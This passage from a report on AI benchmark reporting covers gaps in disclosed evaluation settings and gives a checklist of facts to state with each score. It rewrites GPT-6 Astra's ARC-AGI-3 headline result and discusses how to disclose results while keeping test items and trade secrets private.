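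The gaps are much wider across the field as a whole. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. When a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported a result, the outside evaluator's entries included 16.6% of these settings and the developer's included none. These figures may overstate the gaps, because the shared database may miss a setting that a developer disclosed only in a footnote.

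Reuel and colleagues also found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so most published scores have never been independently checked. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of the cases.

Even the papers that introduce benchmarks leave out basic facts. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) found that none of the eight agent benchmarks it examined gave the cost of running the models, and none fully identified its harness. It recommends publishing a digest, which takes almost no effort. A digest is a short code calculated from the software, and it changes if anyone alters the software.

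Much of this guidance is voluntary, including the draft guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which NIST, the US standards agency, released in January 2026. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols", but El Filali and Bedar point out that the Act barely describes what these should contain.

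### What to state with every score

The failures above, and those in earlier sections, lead to a short list:

| What to state | A case where it mattered |
|---|---|
| Benchmark version and release date | A ranking of FrontierMath results mixed scores from versions 1 and 2 |
| Set of items | Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on public ARC-AGI-3 games in NVIDIA's harness, but its official 30.2% came from semi-private games |
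| Harness, identified exactly | Astra scored 62.7% in one and 99.9% in another |
| Model version, reasoning effort and number of settings tried | Astra's published ARC-AGI-3 score was the best of six |
| Cost | Astra solved more Erdős problems when Epoch AI raised the budget above $300 |
| Number of items and runs | Nobody outside OpenAI can judge the changes on its hallucination test |
| Uncertainty | Fable 5.1's ten-point fall on FrontierMath was only four problems |
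| Who ran the test and who paid for the benchmark | OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath was secret at first |
| Checks for contamination | Soofi S's training data contained GPQA questions |
| Known errors in the items | At least 27% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks are broken |
| Previous best under the same conditions | Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% from another harness |
| Changes since first publication | OpenAI revised eight scores after Astra's launch |

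If a fact is unknown, the evaluator should say so. "No contamination check" is useful information, whereas silence leaves readers guessing.

### Astra's result, rewritten

A headline based on OpenAI's table might read:

> GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, up from 7.8%

A paragraph that follows the list would give a different impression:

> GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 at maximum reasoning effort in the standard harness, at a cost of $26,098. The previous best in that harness was 30.2%, by Claude Opus 5 at high effort. Astra scored 54.8% at high effort. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. With OpenAI's own memory features, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at six effort settings, for $17,332 to $23,457 per run. ARC Prize, which created the benchmark, had published no earlier scores under those conditions. It released the benchmark in March 2026 and last changed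 the scoring rule in April. ARC Prize ran each test once on the semi-private set of 55 games. The standard error of the 62.7% is at most about 6.5 points. OpenAI's systems receive these games during the test, and ARC Prize describes no check for contamination in its announcement. It also mentions no faulty games there, and people can solve all of the games.

The figure of 55 games dates from June, and the standard error depends on it.

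The paragraph also shows that the jump has several possible sizes:

| Comparison | Scores | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Sol in the standard harness, Astra with the adapter | 7.8% to 99.9% | 92.1 |
| Sol and Astra, both in the standard harness | 7.8% to 62.7% | 54.9 |
| Previous best and Astra, both in the standard harness | 30.2% to 62.7% | 32.5 |
| Previous best and Astra, both in the standard harness at high effort | 30.2% to 54.8% | 24.6 |

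The second comparison is the right one for measuring OpenAI's own progress. The last is fairer for measuring progress in the state of the art, and it reduces the headline gain by almost three quarters, to 24.6 points. That gain is still at least 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It may still overstate Astra's lead over the best existing model, because OpenAI's table has no ARC-AGI-3 scores for Claude Fable 5 or 5.1.

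In a one-line report, the harness and the previous best matter most, as in "Astra scores 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, against a previous best of 30.2% in the same harness."

### Private items and trade secrets

The rewritten paragraph reveals no hidden test items or valuable technical methods, so it avoids the objections that developers and benchmark makers may raise to full disclosure. Knowing the number of games, the cost and the name of the harness doesn't help anyone solve a game.

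The objection is stronger for full records of a run, which contain the items and often the answers. Epoch AI therefore publishes complete records only for its public FrontierMath problems, so readers can see how the test works without learning the private problems. For hidden items, evaluators could publish a pass or fail for each one under an anonymous number, which would also allow paired comparisons of models. But repeated results could help a developer tune its system to the hidden items, so evaluators should limit how often they test each developer's models.

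An independent reviewer can also check what the public cannot see. When ARC Prize introduced its verified scores, it kept the test set hidden but had an academic panel review the testing method. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from it in their report. This is particularly useful for tests of dangerous abilities, where the test items could help an attacker. The public then has to trust the independent body, which needs enough access and time to check the developer's claims for itself.

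A neutral organisation can also hold the items and run the test. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. It will initially focus on models that process both images and text.

Trade secrets justify less secrecy than developers might claim. Customers can already use retained reasoning and compaction, so OpenAI can state that Astra used them without publishing the software behind them. A developer can also describe how it searched for leaked test items, and what it found, without releasing its training data. Trade secrets are also no reason to withhold the verdict on each SWE-Bench Pro task, because the tasks are already public.
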